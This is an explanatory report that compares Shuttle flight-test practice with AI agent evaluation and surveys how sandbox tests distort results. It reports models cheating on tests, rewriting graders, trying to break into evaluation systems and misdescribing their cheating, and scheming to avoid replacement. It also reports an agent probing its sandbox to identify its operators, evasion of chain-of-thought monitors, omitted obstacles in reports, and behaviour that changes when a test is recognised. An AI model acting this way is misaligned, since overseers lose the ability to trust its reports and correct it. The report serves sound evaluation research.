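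A design passed if it coped with the wide tolerances. If it failed even with the narrow ones, the engineers had to change it. If it coped with only the narrow ones, a board decided whether to accept the risk or change the design. Managers accepted some cases that combined low stability with strong winds around Mach 5, after engineers showed that the winds expected in the launch month would cause less trouble. NASA also limited the vehicle's angle to the airflow and the position of its centre of gravity on the first flight.

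Weil and Powers also assumed that any single error had at most a 1 in 100 chance of reaching its limit, and wanted the control system to cope with any situation more likely than 1 in 10,000. If two errors are independent, the chance that both reach their limits is 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000, so the system had to cope with any two errors at their limits. If errors follow a normal distribution, a single error 1.6 times its limit is about as rare, so the system had to cope with that too.

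It did much better in simulation. Even the most serious single error had to reach two to three times its limit before control became significantly worse. Weil and Powers estimated a chance of about 1 in 10 trillion that errors would combine to cause a loss of control. That estimate depends on the assumed distribution of errors, because comparing a few aircraft can't show how often such extreme errors occur.

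### Did the first flight stay within them?

The Orbiter did not fly as predicted in at least three respects. One was that, above Mach 10, its centre of pressure was ahead of the predicted position by up to 0.7% of the Orbiter's length, which Young and colleagues describe as well outside the wide tolerance. The 1974 study correctly predicted the direction of the hot-air effect, but even the allowance for it was too small.

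*A Comparison of Hypersonic Vehicle Flight and Prediction Results* (Iliff and Shafer, 1995) describes another wrong prediction, this one about the effect of the Orbiter's thrusters. During the first banking manoeuvre, at Mach 24, the Orbiter swung sideways twice as far as predicted. A swing that large moves an area of intense heating off the nose cap designed to withstand it. At the highest Mach numbers, the rolling force from the thrusters' exhaust was outside the wide tolerance allowed around the prediction. Engineers had measured that force in wind tunnels at Mach 10 or below and at dynamic pressures of at least 75 pounds per square foot, compared with 14 during the manoeuvre.

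The ascent went wrong as well, as Wallace, Austin and colleagues report in *The Space Shuttle Launch Vehicle Aerodynamic Verification Challenges*. In the late 1970s, engineers had widened the tolerances for ascent, which required a gentler flight path that reduced the payload by about 800 pounds. On the first flight, the Shuttle climbed more steeply than planned and dropped its boosters about 10,000 feet too high. The aerodynamic errors exceeded the widened tolerances by so much that engineers at first suspected their analysis of the flight data, but later flights gave similar results. The engineers traced at least part of the error to wind tunnel tests that had not allowed for the temperature of the rocket exhaust.

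Most predictions were much more accurate. The lift-to-drag ratio stayed within its tolerance from high speed down to about Mach 1, and Young and colleagues judged that engineers had predicted the Orbiter's stability and control better than those of most earlier aircraft. The large misses occurred where the wind tunnels had not reproduced hot air, thin air or hot exhaust, so a good average over the whole flight would have hidden them.

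The Orbiter survived because it had margins beyond its tolerances. The body flap could move far enough to balance the unexpected pitching moment, and NASA had made the first entry as gentle as possible. The wide tolerances had led to some of those precautions, even though the actual errors fell outside them.

### Listing every departure from the mission

Engineers also try to find such mismatches before a flight. In "test like you fly", they compare each test with the mission and record every difference. The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that supports US military space programmes, published the practice as a formal method in *The Test Like You Fly Process Guide* (White and Tilney, 2016). An earlier presentation, *"Test Like You Fly" Philosophy Applied to Ground Segment Testing* (White, 2008), sets out a grid with a row for each stage of a mission and a column for each feature of a test,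 such as the environment, hardware configuration and timing. Each cell records whether engineers can, can't or should test that feature at that stage. In the presentation's example, they cannot reproduce the configuration during ascent, or the environment in which a spacecraft first finds the Sun.

A grid like this shows where to look but not which gaps are dangerous, so the Aerospace Corporation's *Design Assurance* also starts from the faults that could end a mission. A realistic test or suitable analysis must rule out each path to such a fault, and managers must treat any path that no test has ruled out as a risk to the whole programme.

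*The Test Like You Fly and Test What You Fly Approach*, by NASA engineers Gill, Gurecki and colleagues, proposes a similar process for the Artemis Moon missions. A team would record each gap as an "exception", score it, work out what problem it could hide, and pass the remaining risk to programme managers. The exceptions would stay in a database that managers could consult before launch. NASA has no agency-wide standard for this, and Gill and colleagues say that programmes often document the gaps at the end, when little time or money remains to close them.

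Two of their examples show what can happen when tests leave out real conditions. Before the Challenger accident in January 1986, the coldest Shuttle launch had been at 53 °F. On the morning of the accident, the boosters were at 25 °F and 8 °F, and tests had not covered temperatures that low. In 2019, Boeing's uncrewed Starliner capsule failed to reach the International Space Station. Boeing acknowledged that it had tested the software in separate pieces and had never run the whole sequence from launch to docking, which takes roughly 48 hours.

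A list can only include differences that someone has noticed, and it does not show what effects they have. For example, listing air pressure as a difference between the J-2's ground tests and flight would not have revealed the protective layer of liquid air.

### Widening the envelope and correcting the model

An aircraft's envelope is the range of speeds, altitudes and loads in which engineers allow it to fly. They normally widen it in steps, comparing each flight with predictions before taking the next step. The X-15's designers expected its windshield to reach 750 °F, but early flights indicated about 1,000 °F, so engineers switched to a more heat-resistant glass. But a step can change too much at once. On a later flight to Mach 6.7, an X-15 carried a dummy jet engine under its tail. Shock waves from the engine raised the heating on its support to about nine times the normal level, melting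 part of the support.

Engineers could not increase the Shuttle's speed in small steps, so they widened other limits instead. The first entry included no test manoeuvres beyond the turns needed to reach the runway. The second included 25 test manoeuvres, and NASA then planned further tests up to the seventeenth flight. Some future payloads would move the centre of gravity forward, which would require different positions for the wing's control surfaces. The engineers gradually moved the surfaces to those positions so that they could measure how the controls behaved before flying such a payload.

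NASA "heavily instrumented" the early flights to get useful data (Romere and Whitnah, 1983). Ordinary test methods worked poorly because the control system quickly damped any movement the crew made. Engineers therefore programmed short pulses that went almost directly to individual control surfaces and thrusters, and a dedicated recorder took 173 readings a second. They updated the simulators with the results, then used the simulators to check the next flight. They also revised the banking manoeuvre after the first flight, and later crews flew the new version nearly the same way every time.

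Instruments can also give wrong readings. Wallace and colleagues report that several key strain gauges on the wing had the wrong scale or reversed polarity, which engineers discovered only after the fifth flight. Even with corrected readings, the measured wing loads did not match the calculated loads.

### What carries over to AI

The distinction between narrow and wide tolerances carries over well. When evaluators rerun an agent, or another group repeats the test, they learn how precisely they know *T*, the rate of a behaviour in the test. That precision corresponds to the narrow tolerance, and the extrapolation gap, *D* − *T*, corresponds to the wide one. Multiplying a confidence interval by 1.5 to cover the gap would be no better grounded than using that factor was for the Shuttle. A better basis for estimating the gap is a record of what evaluators predicted for earlier models and what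 those models then did in deployment. Developers can build that record only if they write down their predictions before release.

Evaluators can also list the ways a test differs from deployment. For AISI's simulated networks, the list would include the missing defenders and the limit on tokens. They can then ask whether each difference makes the agent look more or less dangerous than it would be in deployment. Engineers treat unmatched conditions, such as the specific heat ratio, in the same way.

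The list should also cover any protection the test facility provides. Suppose an agent never deletes a customer's records in a test because its account has no permission to delete anything. That clean result would be as poor a guide to its behaviour with full permissions as the J-2's ground firings were to the engine's behaviour in space. AI testers can also repeat Boeing's mistake by testing each step of a long job separately. An agent that passes every one of those tests may still fail when an early error affects the later steps.

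Staged release, in which a developer gives a model to a few users before many, resembles envelope expansion in flight testing. It works best if each stage changes one thing, such as the number of users or the agent's permissions, so that the developer can tell what caused a new problem. But a small release is a weaker test than a gentle flight, because the forces on an aircraft usually change smoothly and a few pulses can reveal a trend. Rare misbehaviour by an agent may show no such trend, and a small trial will probably miss it.

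### Where the comparison is weak

Engineers know from physics that two flows with matching similarity parameters are equivalent, so they can tell which wind tunnel results apply to which part of a flight. Evaluators know of no such parameter for AI agents. The time a task takes a skilled person is a candidate, because METR's success curves depend on it. But among tasks of about the same length, GPT-5 always solved some and always failed others, so equal length does not make two tasks equivalent.

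Physics gives engineers a large but incomplete advantage over AI evaluators. After four Shuttle flights, engineers had still not found the right parameter for its thrusters, and they set many of the Shuttle's tolerances by judgement. But they had a theory they could use to explain a wrong prediction and correct the next one. An AI evaluator who finds a gap between test and deployment may not know whether the gap will be the same size on another task.

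AI models also change faster than the Shuttle did. The Orbiter's shape was largely settled by 1975, so data from one flight improved the prediction for the next. By contrast, AISI was testing a newer and more successful version of Claude Mythos Preview about a month after the first. A developer may replace a model before collecting enough deployment data to correct predictions about it. The record of past errors can still help, much as Concorde and the XB-70 helped the Shuttle's designers. It will help least with a new kind of ability. The Shuttle's designers faced a similar gap, because no aircraft in that collection had flown anywhere near Mach 24.

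A model may also recognise a test and act differently because of it, which an aircraft does not do. The Shuttle's control system interfered with measurements, but it was responding to the vehicle's motion and would have responded to the same motion on an ordinary flight. Engineers can usually ignore a difference between test and flight that is too small to affect the airflow. But an implausible company name in a file could change an agent's result without making the task easier or harder, so evaluators can't judge an exception only by its effect on the task.

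Weil and Powers could treat two errors at their limits as a rare coincidence and multiply their small probabilities, because nobody was searching for the combination that would make a Shuttle lose control. Doing the same for an AI system under attack would greatly understate the risk, because attackers search for combinations of weaknesses and can repeatedly use any that work.

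## Which features of a sandbox distort the result?

An engineer comparing a ground test with a mission knows to check temperature, pressure and timing, but AI evaluators have had to learn what to check mainly from tests that went wrong. They often find the cause by reading logs, which record an agent's instructions, reasoning and actions step by step.

Kirgis and colleagues read hundreds of logs from well-known agent benchmarks, sorted the problems they found into groups, and compared the groups with reports from METR, AISI and other evaluators. Some problems reduce a score's internal validity and others its external validity. A third group appears only in the steps before the final answer. For example, a coding agent that makes a small typing error and one that deletes a whole branch of a project both count as failures, although only the second has done damage. The study shows that these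 problems occur but not how often, because the logs and published cases were not a random sample.

### Broken and impossible tasks

A capable agent can fail a task because the task is faulty. Half of the 50 tasks in τ-Bench Airline had faults. In one, the traveller's name did not match the database. In another, the tool for upgrading a cabin changed only the price. Several answer keys required the agent to cancel a booking when the airline's policy did not allow it, so an agent that obeyed the policy failed.

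To find the faults, Kirgis and colleagues looked for tasks that agents almost never solved and tasks on which more capable agents did relatively worse. They used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to identify, from the logs of failed runs, which failures were the benchmark's fault, and then checked every task by hand. The models found nearly all the faulty tasks but also flagged many sound ones. The researchers agreed with 23 of the 35 tasks GPT-5 flagged and 24 of the 33 Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged, so relying on GPT-5 alone would have meant discarding 12 sound tasks.

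Grading errors can also distort the result. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug in one of METR's task sets that understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results, the grader accepted too narrow a range of numerical answers and understated Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 17%.

A task can also stop an agent before it reaches the part that tests the ability being evaluated. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the first version of the model failed on the industrial range, Cooling Tower, after getting stuck in the range's ordinary office-computing sections. The failure is therefore weak evidence about the model's ability to attack industrial equipment.

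In a propensity evaluation, an impossible task can make an agent look worse behaved than it would be on a task it could solve, because cheating is the only way left to succeed. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) describes a hacking task that staff had accidentally made unsolvable. One model kept trying to cheat and even tried to break into AISI's evaluation systems. People set agents impossible tasks in deployment too, so evaluators should keep such results but report them separately. They can catch most broken tasks by having a person solve each one first. METR's timed attempts by professionals serve this purpose for most of its tasks.

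### Answers to find and graders to satisfy

An agent can also get credit for a task without doing it. Kirgis and colleagues describe agents that were supposed to answer questions by researching them online, but instead found the benchmark's dataset on a public website and copied the answers. On SWE-Bench, the test of bug fixing, agents found the programmers' later fix in the project's version history. Another agent had to reproduce a figure from a scientific paper by running the paper's code, but took the result from a text file instead. Some agents rewrote the evaluation code so that it reported success.

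When an agent looks up the published solution to a hacking exercise, it shows some skill, but its result overstates the skill that the evaluator set out to measure. One objection is that the shortcut is still a success, and that a real attacker may search the web too. Kirgis and colleagues reply that a benchmark is supposed to predict how an agent will perform in practice. A company's private network has no published solution to look up.

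AISI has measured how often models attempt this in its hacking tests, where an agent must find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated system. It counts an action as cheating if it is a shortcut to the goal that falls outside the task's scope or breaks the task's rules. A language-model monitor searched the logs for such actions. All five models tested tried to cheat in some runs, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives GPT-5.4's rate as 14.1%. These rates are lower bounds, because the monitor can miss cases. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than others.

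Asking a model whether it cheated is a poor way to find out. When AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat, the models described those attempts as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating, and sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. AISI therefore has staff review the logs behind its published capability results. To the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated those results, but reviewers can rule out only cheating they recognise.

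### Simulated customers and tidy requests

Many benchmarks use a language model to play the person the agent is helping. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this substitution on 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-Bench. The same agent, based on GPT-5.2, served customers played by 451 people and, separately, by 31 simulators. It succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with people, but did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable.

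The simulated customers were easier to deal with than real ones. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages and brief in only 1%, compared with 15% and 29% for people. Simulators also tended to give a full name, email address and order number at once, whereas a person might mention only a return and a first name. When something went wrong, people were more likely to blame the agent, while some simulators calmly suggested another approach.

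Written task statements can be unusually clean in the same way. A grader that checks for one right answer works only if the instructions settle every detail that affects the answer, so benchmark authors try to leave nothing out. Real requests often omit something, and an agent in deployment has to notice the omission and ask. An agent that performs well on complete instructions may therefore do worse with real ones. (Very tidy requests may also help a model to recognise a test.)

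Zhou and colleagues did not vary these features one at a time, so it is unclear which of them made the agent's job easier. Extra detail alone does not fully explain it. UserLM-8B, a model trained to imitate users, gave nearly twice as many order numbers and similar identifiers per message as people did, yet the agent succeeded less often with it than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower success rate to the simulator's difficulty in following its role. In a trial on 50 tasks, instructing a simulator to behave more like a person made some of its habits more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale.

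The error varies with the population as well as the task's difficulty. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that simulated shoppers were least accurate as substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. Zhou and colleagues recruited a mostly English-speaking American group, so a correction based on their results might not work for other populations.

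One suggestion, cheaper than replacing every simulator, is to have people repeat a sample of the tasks that covers each subject and includes both easy and hard cases, then see whether the ranking of agents and the main conclusions change. The same exercise can test the grader. In the τ-Bench study, people disagreed with the automatic grader on 70.6% of the runs it failed, which they considered successes, and on a third of the runs it passed, which they considered failures or only partial successes. People are not always the better judges, since a customer may be pleased with a refund that the company's policy forbids, but disagreement on that scale shows that the grader's criteria differed from theirs.

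### Simulated tools

The tools in a test may be imitations too. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 40 benchmarks, published between April 2023 and March 2026, that test whether agents behave safely. In 34, agents used a prepared set of tools in an isolated environment, and in one, a language model imitated the tools. Only five came closer to deployment. Four of these ran real software in containers (isolated environments on an ordinary computer), and one used live websites.

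The ToolEmu benchmark used GPT-4 to imitate 311 tools by inventing their output. This cut the time for a test from about eight hours to about 15 minutes. People who checked the failures it found judged 68.8% of them to be genuine risks, so almost a third were false alarms. Imitated tools can also make a test miss a real failure, for instance if one returns a harmless error where the real tool would have deleted a file.

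Li and colleagues argue that less realistic environments make agents look safer. They point to OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark with real tools in containers, where agents behaved unsafely in 50% to 86% of the tasks that gave them an opening, even with harmless requests. The rate on ToolEmu, which imitates tools, was 23.9%. This comparison is weak because 23.9% was the rate for the safest agent tested on ToolEmu, and the two benchmarks used different tasks. A fair test would give one agent the same tasks with both imitated and real tools.

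None of the benchmarks in the review had been checked against records of incidents in deployment, so there is little basis for saying which of them predicts harm best. Their safety rankings also differ. Li and colleagues ran 12 models on four of the benchmarks and compared the rankings using Kendall's *W*, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. *W* was 0.10, no better than chance. Grok 4.20 ranked as the least safe model on AgentHarm, which asks agents to carry out harmful tasks, but as the safest on AgentDojo, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the safest on AgentHarm, but every attack against it on AgentDojo succeeded.

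These benchmarks test different risks, so a model could really be good at resisting one and bad at another. One of the four benchmarks could also hardly rank the models, because ten of the 12 models scored zero on it. Still, a company that chose a model using AgentHarm alone could easily pick one unsuitable for reading its customers' emails.

### Agents without the power to do harm

An agent can pass a safety test because of its permissions rather than its judgement. For example, it may delete no records only because its account doesn't allow it to. Li and colleagues reviewed 40 benchmarks and found that 26 gave agents only a fixed, limited set of tools. They warn that this makes it hard to tell whether an agent is safe or just lacks the power to do harm.

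An agent's lack of skill can produce the same reassuring result. WASP, the benchmark that used live websites, hid malicious instructions in web pages and tested whether agents followed them. The attacks partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases, but agents often failed to finish what the attacker wanted. The paper calls this "security by incompetence". This protection disappears when a more capable model replaces the old one.

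Li and colleagues describe a 2026 study of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals, such as avoiding replacement. In one setting, removing a single tool cut the rate of scheming from 59% to 3%. An evaluator who tested the model only without that tool would have thought it nearly harmless. The 59% figure would be just as misleading for a company whose agents lack the tool.

Evaluators can detect this artefact by giving the agent the permissions it will have in deployment, but with fake money and copied records, and by counting attempted as well as completed harms. They also need to measure how well the agent does legitimate tasks. In 24 of the 40 benchmarks, the score covered only unsafe behaviour, so an agent that refused every request would look perfectly safe. Li and colleagues recommend comparing the safety of agents that do equally well on legitimate tasks.

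### Missing defenders, colleagues and history

No one defends AISI's simulated networks, which makes them easier to attack. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran an attacking agent on the same simulated networks with and without other agents closing weaknesses and responding to intrusions. The defenders greatly reduced the attacker's success and in some set-ups stopped it completely. Several of the researchers work for companies that build security agents or run cyber exercises, and some of their defenders had full control of every machine. The results are therefore better evidence that undefended tests overstate an attacker's success than of how much they overstate it, and they are not a sound basis for adjusting AISI's scores. AISI plans to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks.

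Agents in a company may also work with other agents, and a test of one agent provides little evidence of how the group will behave. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which attackers tried to make agents run dangerous code. The attackers succeeded 62.5% of the time against a single agent and 83.7% of the time against a group with a central coordinator. Human colleagues could make an agent do better in deployment than in the sandbox, because they can answer its questions and catch its mistakes.

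Most tests also begin with a fresh copy of the environment and end after one task. An agent in deployment may work for weeks, building up notes, files and a long conversation. When the conversation grows too long for the model to handle, software usually replaces the older parts with a summary. If the summary leaves out an instruction such as "confirm before acting", the agent will carry on without it. Li and colleagues cite real incidents in which agents took destructive actions after losing instructions this way, but none of the 40 benchmarks tested for this problem. Existing memory tests concentrate on attackers who plant false information. To find failures that need no attacker, Li and colleagues recommend running each agent for at least ten sessions and watching for changes in behaviour.

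### Limits on tokens and time

An evaluator has to stop each run at some point, and a run stopped too early counts as a failure. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured how agents' scores changed as their token budgets grew. Agents needed a budget of at least 10 million tokens to solve about 8% of AISI's short hacking tasks. On two sets of software engineering tasks, performance rose by about 25% when the budget grew from one million tokens to 10 million.

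Across 289 hacking and software tasks, AISI found that agents need more tokens for tasks that would take a skilled person longer. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those are also the tasks that determine a time horizon. AISI estimated the length of hacking task at which the leading models succeed 80% of the time. The estimate was about two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million.

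A tight token budget can also understate how fast models are improving, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released over the previous year, the upward trend in AISI's time horizons was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. Comparing two models can therefore understate the difference between them even if both received the same budget.

An evaluator can check for this artefact by plotting the score against the token budget. If the score is still rising when the test ends, it is only a lower bound on the model's ability. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports scores for seven models on two simulated networks that had not levelled off as the budget grew. But on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check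 its own work, for example by running code.

A larger budget is not always more realistic, because attackers and customers have to pay for tokens too. AISI describes a measure, proposed by the security company Irregular, that divides the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. If each attempt costs $100 and one in ten succeeds, a success costs $1,000. An evaluator can compare that figure with what a real attacker might be willing to spend.

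### A different version from the one people use

Evaluators sometimes remove a model's safeguards. AISI tests for misuse with some safety filters disabled and with access to the open internet. This is a sensible way to learn what an attacker could do after getting past the filters, but it overstates the help an ordinary user could get from the released model. Leaving safeguards on can cause the opposite error in a capability evaluation. Kirgis and colleagues cite AISI researchers who found that they had underestimated models' hacking ability because they had counted runs as failures when some models refused the task and others quietly stopped working on it.

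The sandbox's scaffold can also differ from the one used in deployment. Developers increasingly train their models to work with their own scaffolds, so a model may fail in an evaluator's open-source scaffold but succeed in the developer's product. In several of the evaluations that Kirgis and colleagues reviewed, tool-use errors appeared in at least half of the failed tasks.

Different versions of a model can share the same name. Shah describes a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview that completed Cooling Tower, which the April version had failed to do, so a reader who knew only the earlier result would have underestimated the newer version. Evaluators can guard against this by publishing the exact version, safeguards and scaffold with each score, and by repeating a sample of the tests on the deployed system.

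### Artefacts and checks

The directions in this table assume that everything else about the test matches deployment.

| Artefact | Direction of the error | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Broken task or wrong answer key | Understates ability | Have a person solve the task first, and read the logs of tasks that almost every agent fails |
| Impossible task | Understates ability and can overstate cheating | Report these runs separately from solvable tasks |
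| Answers the agent can find, or a grader it can trick | Overstates ability | Review the logs of successful runs with both people and an automated monitor |
| Simulated users | Often overstates ability, but can understate it on hard tasks | Have people repeat a sample of easy and hard tasks |
| Unusually clean task statements | Overstates ability | Repeat tasks with details missing, as in real requests |
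| Simulated tools | Either direction | Repeat the same tasks with real software in a container |
| Few tools or permissions | Understates harm | Match the permissions of deployment and count attempts at harm |
| No defenders or alarms | Overstates ability to attack | Run the same network with and without defenders |
| No colleagues or other agents | Either direction | Test the whole group that will work together |
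| No lasting state | Can understate harm | Run many sessions without resetting the agent's memory |
| Limits on tokens or time | Understates ability | Raise the limit until the score stops rising |
| Safeguards removed for the test | Overstates harm from ordinary use | Test with safeguards on and off |
| Refusals counted as failures | Understates ability | Read the logs of failed runs and count refusals separately |
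| Different scaffold or model version | Either direction | Repeat a sample of tests on the released system |

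## Do models act differently when they recognise a test?

Many of the artefacts in the table above, such as a customer who volunteers an order number, a network that nobody defends or an oddly tidy request, could also show a model that it is in a test. Leading models recognise most tests when asked to. Experiments have given conflicting results on how much recognising a test changes their behaviour, and even on whether it makes them look safer or less safe.

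### Three measures of evaluation awareness

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (June 2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in three ways. For the first, evaluation detection, they gave a separate copy of GPT-5.2 the full record of a finished run and asked whether it came from a test or from ordinary use. For the second, stated awareness, they used a monitor to search the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts) for unprompted remarks that its alignment was being tested, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend.

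The last measure was metagaming, which OpenAI defines as reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario's story. A model that reasons about how a grader will score its work is metagaming, even if it never mentions a test.

| Where the runs came from | Labelled a test when asked | Stated awareness of an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
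| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (bug fixing) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| MonorepoBench (coding) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (question answering) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |

The measures differ widely on the same runs. GPT-5.2 almost never reasoned about grading during the mathematics problems, but when asked, it labelled nearly all of them as tests. An evaluator who only searched the chain of thought would greatly underestimate the model's ability to recognise tests. But a model that can identify a test when asked may not be considering whether it is in one while it works, so the detection rate can overstate how often recognition affects a run.

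The detector's reasoning shows that it relied mainly on obvious formatting cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests mostly involved people casually trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. Such mistakes matter too, because an agent that thinks a real system is a simulation may do real damage.

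The gap between 5% and 99% probably makes detection look easier than it is for agents at work. Williams and colleagues took their real conversations from ChatGPT and left out conversations with attached files and all traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Two of the test sets were agentic coding tasks, which are easier to tell apart from chats than from real coding jobs.

*EvalDetectBench* (2026) allows a fairer comparison because it separates chats from coding sessions. It has 413 test runs, 98 of them agentic, and 333 deployment runs, 145 of them agentic. It also collects new test runs from each model under study, instead of showing every model the same existing transcripts, and combines the answers to several differently worded questions into one probability.

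Researchers can also look inside a model for signs that it recognises a test. They train a probe, which is a simple classifier, on the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) found that probes could separate test prompts from deployment prompts, although the models hadn't been trained to distinguish them. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a model may make this distinction internally but rarely mention it, and a stronger internal signal doesn't necessarily have a larger effect on behaviour. That paper compared three benchmarks with real chats, so the signal it found could partly reflect the style of benchmark questions.

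### What an agent can learn from its surroundings

Unlike a chat model, which sees only the text of the conversation, an agent can explore the environment it runs in. In AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, researchers put the open-source agent OpenClaw in one of the institute's sandboxes and told it to find out how and why they had deployed it. At first, the agent's only network access was an internal connection to language models.

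The agent identified the organisation as AISI and worked out the full name of an employee operating it, the cloud provider and the hardware. It found a list of more than a thousand customised models and used their names to reconstruct an accurate timeline of some of AISI's research. The researchers tightened the sandbox after each round, but the agent repeatedly found another route to the same information. It concluded from the set-up and its prior knowledge of AISI's work that it was in a sandboxed evaluation.

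OpenClaw had instructions to investigate, so the experiment shows what an agent can learn and not how often one would try unprompted. The experiment also suggests that evaluators can't solve the problem just by removing identifying details. AISI points out that an empty environment can be a sign of a test. A real company's computers contain old files, half-finished work and other people's accounts, and a convincing sandbox would need them too.

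### Awareness in newer models

Evaluation awareness has risen in models from several developers. In June 2026, Chow reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that evaluation awareness in Chinese models had risen from almost none to nearly the level of American models within a few months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for instance, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. According to the trade publication Forkast, OpenAI's system card shows that GPT-5.6 Sol engages in metagaming more often than GPT-5.5.

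Training seems to produce this awareness even when developers try to prevent it. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about work at the evaluator Apollo Research, the speaker describes a short training run from which researchers had removed examples that mentioned being in a test. Stated awareness still rose. The speaker expects the same wherever developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. That prediction goes beyond the evidence from one small run, but the speaker also cites a rise during the training of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with a different procedure from the one it used for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5.

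OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 17, 2026), which Mowshowitz (2026) summarises in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. The two models behaved similarly on most alignment tests, although GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

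The similar scores have at least two explanations. Recognising a test may have little effect on how the models behave on these tests, so the newer model's greater awareness made no difference. Or the newer model may behave worse than the older one when it doesn't suspect a test, and its greater awareness hid the decline. Mowshowitz leans towards the second, more pessimistic explanation and expects later Astra models to recognise every test. The scores can't show which explanation is right, because the two models differ in many ways besides awareness. OpenAI had already advised readers of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* to weigh an absence of observed failures alongside the findings on awareness.

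### From recognition to behaviour

How far recognition distorts a result depends on how often it happens and how much it changes behaviour. Let *q*<sub>T</sub> be the share of test runs that a model treats as tests, *q*<sub>D</sub> the share of deployment runs that it treats as tests, and Δ the change in the rate of some behaviour when it does so. If Δ is the same everywhere and test and deployment are otherwise identical, the extrapolation gap is

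*D* − *T* = (*q*<sub>D</sub> − *q*<sub>T</sub>) × Δ.

Suppose recognising a test makes a model 10 percentage points less likely to misbehave. If GPT-5.2 believed it was being tested only when it said so, it would believe this 0.018% of the time in deployment and 26.8% of the time in a scheming test, and misbehaviour would be 2.7 points more common in deployment. If it believed this whenever it would have said so on request, the shares would be 5.38% and 99.99%, and the gap would be 9.5 points. The true shares could lie anywhere between these, and Δ, the effect of recognition on misbehaviour, has to be measured by experiment.

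Comparing runs in which a model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't can give a misleading estimate of Δ, because the same feature of a scenario can affect both the remark and the behaviour. Imagine 1,000 runs, half in contrived scenarios and half in realistic ones. In the contrived half, the model mentions a test 80% of the time and misbehaves 5% of the time. In the realistic half, it mentions a test 10% of the time and misbehaves 20% of the time. Within each half, it misbehaves equally often whether or not it mentions a test. Across all 1,000 runs, however, it misbehaves in about 7% of the runs where it mentions a test and 17% of the runs where it doesn't.

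Altogether, the model would misbehave in 30 of the 450 runs that mention a test (6.7%) and in 95 of the other 550 (17.3%). Recognising the test would seem to cut misbehaviour by more than half, even though it had no effect. Cause and effect can also run the other way, since reasoning about a forbidden shortcut may lead a model to reason about whether it is being watched.

Averaging together all the runs in which a model mentions being tested can also hide opposite effects. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* sorted Qwen3-32B's remarks about being tested by the kind of test they described. The model was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply with a request when its remarks described a test of instruction-following than when they described a test of its boundaries.

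### Experiments that change what the model is told

The most direct experiment is to tell a model that it is in a test, keep the task the same and see what changes. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, did this at OpenAI with long tasks in which an agent has to decide how to respond to a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. Telling the agent only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose of the evaluation moved its success rate substantially in one direction, and telling it an incorrect purpose moved the rate in the other.

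Hsu and Arnesen also compared the tests with similar decisions in real use. All six models did worse in the tests, so these evaluations made the agents look less safe than they were. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. For example, an agent that misidentifies a test as one of persistence might bypass a restriction it would follow in real use.

The experiment shows that a model's beliefs about a test's purpose can change the result. It is weaker evidence that such beliefs caused the gap between test results and real use, because real tasks also differ from test tasks in other ways.

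A smaller experiment found a large effect in the opposite direction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to the start of a honeypot, a task with a tempting but improper shortcut. The line described the environment as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. With the line added, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 7% of runs, down from 34%. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

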